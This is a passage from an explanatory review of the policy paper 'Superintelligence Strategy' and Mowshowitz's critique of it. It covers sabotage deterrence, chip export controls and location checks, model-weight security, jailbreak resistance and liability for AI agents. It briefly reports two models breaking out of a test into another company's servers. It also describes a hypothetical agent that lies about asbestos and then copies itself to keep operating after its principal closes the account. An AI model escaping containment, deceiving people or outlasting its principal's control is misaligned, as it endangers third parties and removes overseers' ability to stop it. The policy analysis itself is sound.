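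The arithmetic leaves out some reasons a government might hold back. Abecassis acknowledged that leaders are often risk-averse and might not start an expensive project that will probably fail. A government also has less to fear from giving up if it expects its rivals to be stopped too, which is why MAIM is meant to be mutual.

The defensive spending that Hendrycks and Khoja point to raises c. They add that each attack shows the attacker's willingness to go further, which raises c again, though probably not to a tenth of the value of world domination.

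A better argument for deterrence by sabotage is that rivals can aim the threat at the riskiest methods. Suppose other states would stop a recursion nine times out of ten but would mostly leave slower, supervised research alone. A government that still wanted superintelligence would then have good reason to choose the slower route. The threat of sabotage could therefore make the world safer even if it never persuaded anyone to give up on superintelligence. But this works only if rivals can tell from outside which method a laboratory is using.

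### Building MAIM deliberately

Mowshowitz thought that deliberate planning by governments would improve the odds of stopping a project without a war. If they agree in advance which projects are acceptable and what they will do about the others, an attack is less likely to come as a shock. He noted that the Cold War powers did some of this. The closest parallel is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and so left themselves open to each other's retaliation. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But neither side gave up much, because their missile defences didn't work very well, whereas under MAIM states would have to leave their most valuable technology exposed.

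Mowshowitz's main objection is that the rewards for secrecy and cheating are "immense". An agreement increases them in one respect, because a state that secretly keeps developing AI while the others hold back gets further ahead than it would in an open race. Superintelligence Strategy itself calls MAIM a "wicked problem" that states would have to keep managing as the technology changed.

Building data centres in remote places would also go against the past practice of some likely participants. Mowshowitz pointed out that various countries and armed groups have hidden their military work, hardened it or placed it among civilians to use them as human shields. A government that mainly wants to avoid an attack may prefer to build its data centres near civilians, such as next to a hospital.

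Moving data centres to remote places might not be enough, even if a government acts in good faith. The drones in the Gulf interrupted banking because Amazon's data centres served banks, and they would have done the same if the buildings had been in the desert. To those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney also suggests separating AI data centres from critical civilian and military infrastructure. He warns that AI is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could look more aggressive than the attacker intended. Separation would be expensive because companies help pay for their chips by using them to serve ordinary customers.

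Mowshowitz also thought that the people in power in America in 2025 made the task harder. Wildeford and Delaney write that opponents of any administration could portray a deal made under a Chinese threat as weakness or as giving in to blackmail. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 suggests that the two governments can at least discuss such things, but asking American companies to leave their data centres open to Chinese sabotage goes much further.

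Inspections may be the most useful part of the package. A LessWrong reader of Mowshowitz's review imagined an international agency that would inspect everything from chip-making machines to data centres and limit the size of training runs. Any country that refused inspection would face immediate attack. But the reader argued that a world able to set up such an agency could probably coordinate on AI well enough without MAIM.

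Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this gets the order of events wrong. They argue that states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. Spying and sabotage would come first, and inspections would gradually take over. Both positions could be right, since MAIM could be needed to get good inspections and unnecessary once they exist. But a state that can't yet see which projects are dangerous has to threaten something else to get inspectors in. Abecassis thought this would mean threatening harmless AI projects, or things unrelated to AI. He said such a threat seemed unprecedented, and he expected states to resist it as blackmail.

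Mowshowitz concluded that deliberately building MAIM would be "a heavy lift" even if everyone involved supported it, but that governments should try to have the option "in your back pocket". He made an exception for anyone who wants to throw the steering wheel out of the window, as a driver might in a game of chicken to show that they can't swerve and so force the other driver to. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar American strategy, with hardened data centres, deliberate secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation against saboteurs. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

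Having the option ready requires preparing attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres among the more manageable technical tasks, but it was the only task on that list that Mowshowitz didn't think was obviously beneficial. He had no such reservations about preparing for inspections. Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, because any agreement to slow down would need verification.

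## What did Mowshowitz make of nonproliferation and competitiveness?

Mowshowitz had far fewer objections to the plan's other two parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness, which he called conventional. He agreed with most of both, but thought America was doing a poor job even of the easier tasks.

### Why limit who has advanced AI?

Nonproliferation, which is aimed at terrorists and rogue states, has three parts. Governments would track AI chips and stop smugglers. Developers would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Safeguards would stop people from using publicly available AI to do serious harm.

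Mowshowitz supported these limits partly because states can deter each other only if few of them are at the frontier. Each additional contender adds a project to watch and a leader who must believe the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat means little to an extremist group with a large stock of chips, because deterrence relies on rational opponents.

Mowshowitz also thought that controlling chip exports was normal. America already did it, and many other industries have similar rules. He dismissed the small minority who compare ordinary enforcement to totalitarian surveillance. A reader of his review agreed that countries have feared rivals getting useful technology since the invention of iron working, but pointed out that nobody knows how large an advantage AI will give.

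Mowshowitz also conceded that he didn't know how much damage people could do by misusing future AI, and told his readers that they didn't know either. Defenders will have AI too, though many still run old software. He therefore weighed the benefits of limits against their drawbacks, and wanted governments to prepare limits early so that they would be less expensive and restrict freedom less if they became necessary. Suppose, for example, that a chip-tracking system costs $1 billion to set up now and $20 billion to improvise in an emergency. Setting it up now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 5%.

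### Chip exports

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, though trusted companies could skip it if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there and confirm that chips declared obsolete were out of use.

Nonproliferation can delay a weaker group but probably can't stop it forever, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a group with 1/32 as much as a leading laboratory would gain that ability five years later. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that nonproliferation mainly gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

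When Mowshowitz called export controls "deeply ordinary and obviously wise", the United States was planning to tighten them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how much computing power particular countries could import, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and gave companies 120 days to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

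The administration then also loosened the older controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such exports, but now they would judge each application on its merits. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and could ship no more than half as many of each chip to China as they had shipped to American customers.

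In November 2026 the government tightened the rules elsewhere. BIS (2026) explained that Chinese companies could get round restrictions on buying chips by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the combined power of 570 of the best chips covered by the January rule. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

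By late 2026, China could buy H200 chips more easily than when Mowshowitz wrote, but Chinese companies had a harder time renting them abroad. The stricter worldwide system he had welcomed never took effect in full, and the November rule formally abolished most of it.

These rules also serve a somewhat different purpose from nonproliferation as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes it. They mostly restrict China, which already has advanced AI developers. The paper calls for stopping smuggling to China, but it also expresses hope that Beijing will guard its own chips against terrorists, much as Russia secured dangerous materials with American help after the Soviet collapse. Restricting sales to China may help America stay ahead, but it does little to encourage that kind of cooperation.

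### Checking where the chips are

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes updating the software built into AI chips so that they can prove roughly where they are. This works by sending a chip a signal and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. Signals from several known places narrow down the location enough to tell which country the chip is in. A chip that crosses a forbidden border could then switch itself off.

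In March 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that the United States could presumably do this but hadn't. Two months later, members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The revision extends the deadline to a year and would let the Commerce Department choose inspections or signed declarations instead of location signals. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) (2026) expected the department to need ten more employees to run the scheme.

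Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the revised bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming has time to move chips. Rehman has no legal training, but her objection is sensible and makes a good case for location signals, which could be used to check a chip at any time.

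The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. It had already announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes, but smugglers have no reason to use it.

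Mowshowitz's remark still held in early December 2026, 21 months after he made it, because Congress had not made the checks compulsory. Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass chip export legislation as part of the annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### Whom should laboratories keep out?

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model and remove its safeguards. If the thief publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend fairly ordinary precautions, such as limiting access to staff who need it, vetting employees more thoroughly and sharing government intelligence about hackers. They also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist.

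*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for laboratories to be secure only against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders. It calls security against a superpower's spies "implausible", citing the same problems of time and staffing that Hendrycks raised against an American monopoly. It adds that trying would make escalation more likely, since rivals who can no longer observe a project may assume the worst.

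This creates a problem that Mowshowitz didn't discuss. If China can steal an American model, then terrorists can steal it from China, or from any other country that has copied it. American security against terrorists then depends on how well the least careful government with a copy guards it. The plan therefore relies on the hope that China will guard dangerous AI in its own interest.

It may also be hard to stop terrorists without stopping spies. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a spy could watch most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Patching known flaws would keep out less capable hackers without stopping such a spy. But Mowshowitz expected AI to automate attacks on every kind of computer system, and a terrorist group with such an AI might find unknown flaws too. A laboratory would then need security much closer to superpower-proof just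 to keep terrorists out, which would make MAIM harder to operate.

American law has moved away from controlling weights. The AI Diffusion Rule included a new export control on the weights of some advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the weights. The November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Morrison Foerster. The original control would not have applied to models that developers release openly.

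### Do the safeguards work?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to catch harmful questions and answers. They can also build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is processing something about weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* claimed these methods could make models "significantly resistant to manipulation", and cited systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone succeeded.

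Mowshowitz was "not yet convinced". As of March 2025, he wrote, nobody had made an AI impossible to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) without making it much less useful for everyday work. The two positions are closer than they look, because an AI can resist almost every attempt and still be jailbroken by someone who tries often enough. If one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, someone who automates 20,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

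Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose safeguards beyond the model itself. They want companies to check the identity of customers who ask for sensitive help, so that a virologist can get it and an anonymous new account can't. A company that bans people after a few suspicious requests can prevent most of those 20,000 attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to test safeguards, and developers to be presumed partly responsible if someone uses their AI to cause a catastrophe. These measures seem worth having even if Mowshowitz is right about the models, but most of them are useless once someone has the weights.

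Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by the measures for controlling an intelligence recursion. Developers would limit what the AIs doing their research can do, cut them off from the internet and have other AIs watch them for deception. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't present this as a complete solution, and calls a recursion "currently ill-advised". In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's servers, which is a reason to share his doubts about keeping AIs contained.

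He added that good answers to this problem would be an argument for going ahead rather than for MAIM. But better methods of control could alarm a government that worries about American dominance, even though they would calm one that worries about runaway AI. Superintelligence Strategy also depends on these methods for its planned ending, a slow recursion under international supervision.

### Tame and wicked problems

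*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and change as people try to solve them. It lists examples of both to show that managing AI is not primarily a technical challenge. Mowshowitz went through the tame problems and found that even they were not going very well.

| Tame task | Mowshowitz's verdict in March 2025 | A wicked problem in the same area |
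|---|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse harmful requests | Jailbreaks still work on every useful system | Coordinate nonproliferation among countries |
| Prepare cyberattacks on AI data centres | Presumably under way in secret, and not obviously a good idea | Define escalation thresholds |
| Add location checks to chips | Feasible, but not done | Enforce export controls |
| Patch known flaws in developers' computers | Hopefully going well, but everyone else's old systems need it too | Counter insider threats |
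| Design military drones | Not good enough, given their importance | Keep meaningful human control over AI-assisted command |
| Make AI better at valuable work | Rapid progress, with many missed opportunities | Preserve stability as AI automates jobs |
| Make current AIs follow instructions | Under way, but deserves perhaps ten times the investment | Steer a population of AIs during a recursion |

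Location checks are an example of how a tame problem can stall for reasons that have little to do with engineering. If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia knew how to do them, and lobbying and a slow Congress caused the delay. The difficulty in the last row is that Mowshowitz expected current methods of making AIs follow instructions to fail with superintelligence, so developers might learn little about the wicked problem by solving the tame one.

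### Chips, drones and scientists

Mowshowitz found the competitiveness section "somewhat tacked on" but mostly uncontroversial. Its main economic proposal is to make advanced AI chips domestically, with subsidies to cover the higher cost. The West gets nearly all of these chips from Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. An invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, because China has been spending heavily on its own chip industry.

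Mowshowitz thought almost everyone supported making chips in America in principle. He complained that Trump endorsed the goal while calling for an end to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Domestic chipmaking is also in some tension with MAIM, which relies partly on a fragile chip supply that rivals can disrupt. A country with its own factories is less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan but harder to sabotage.

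*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries stop relying on Chinese drone parts and use AI more in military command and cyberattacks. It warns that an officer supervising a very fast system may end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept", and proposes reserving human approval for the attacks most likely to escalate a conflict. Mowshowitz made the related point that people who are nominally in charge but can't exercise their authority have already lost control.

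Mowshowitz was most exasperated about immigration. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and it proposes a reliable immigration route for AI scientists, separate from wider reform. Mowshowitz thought this was the most obvious thing in the world to do and called the failure to do it a "massive unforced error". Policy moved further from his advice in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

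### When an AI agent causes harm

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three legal duties for AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They should take reasonable care not to harm the public, never say anything they know to be false, and be loyal to the person they work for (the "principal"), which includes keeping them informed. Companies and customers would decide the rest. Mowshowitz accepted that a short section couldn't cover everything, but he listed several large gaps.

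Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to find someone cheap to remove old insulation. The agent hires a small firm and tells it, falsely, that a laboratory has tested the insulation for asbestos. The workers go without masks and breathe in asbestos. The agent has clearly broken its duties to take care and not to lie, and probably its duty to keep the landlord informed. But who compensates the workers?

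The party at fault could be the landlord, who never asked for a lie, the company that sold the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. The paper proposes holding developers partly responsible for malicious use that causes significant harm, but the landlord had no malicious intent. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest giving every agent an identifier that links it to a person or company, and they imagine insurers covering the damage. The identifier would help the workers find someone to sue, and insurance might get them paid, but a court would still have to decide who was at fault.

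Intent is another difficulty, because fraud usually requires that someone knowingly deceived the victim. The landlord didn't know about the lie, and it isn't clear that a court could say the agent "knew" anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* would avoid this by preventing AIs from committing the acts that laws forbid, whatever their state of mind. But its own ban on lying covers only statements that an agent knows to be false, so someone must still determine what an AI knows. According to the paper, this is easier to test in AIs than in humans.

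If the landlord cancels when he learns what happened, he may still owe the firm its fee. When a human agent signs a contract, whether the principal is bound generally depends on what authority he gave the agent or appeared to give it. Mowshowitz wanted to know whether AI agents could sign contracts and make payments at all, and when these would bind the human.

Finally, the agent might copy itself to a rented server and keep hiring firms after the landlord closes his account. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that other AI agents refuse to deal with any agent that has no legitimate person or company behind it. This might cut off a runaway agent's money and services if nearly everyone cooperates, but it doesn't settle who must shut the agent down or who compensates its next victims.
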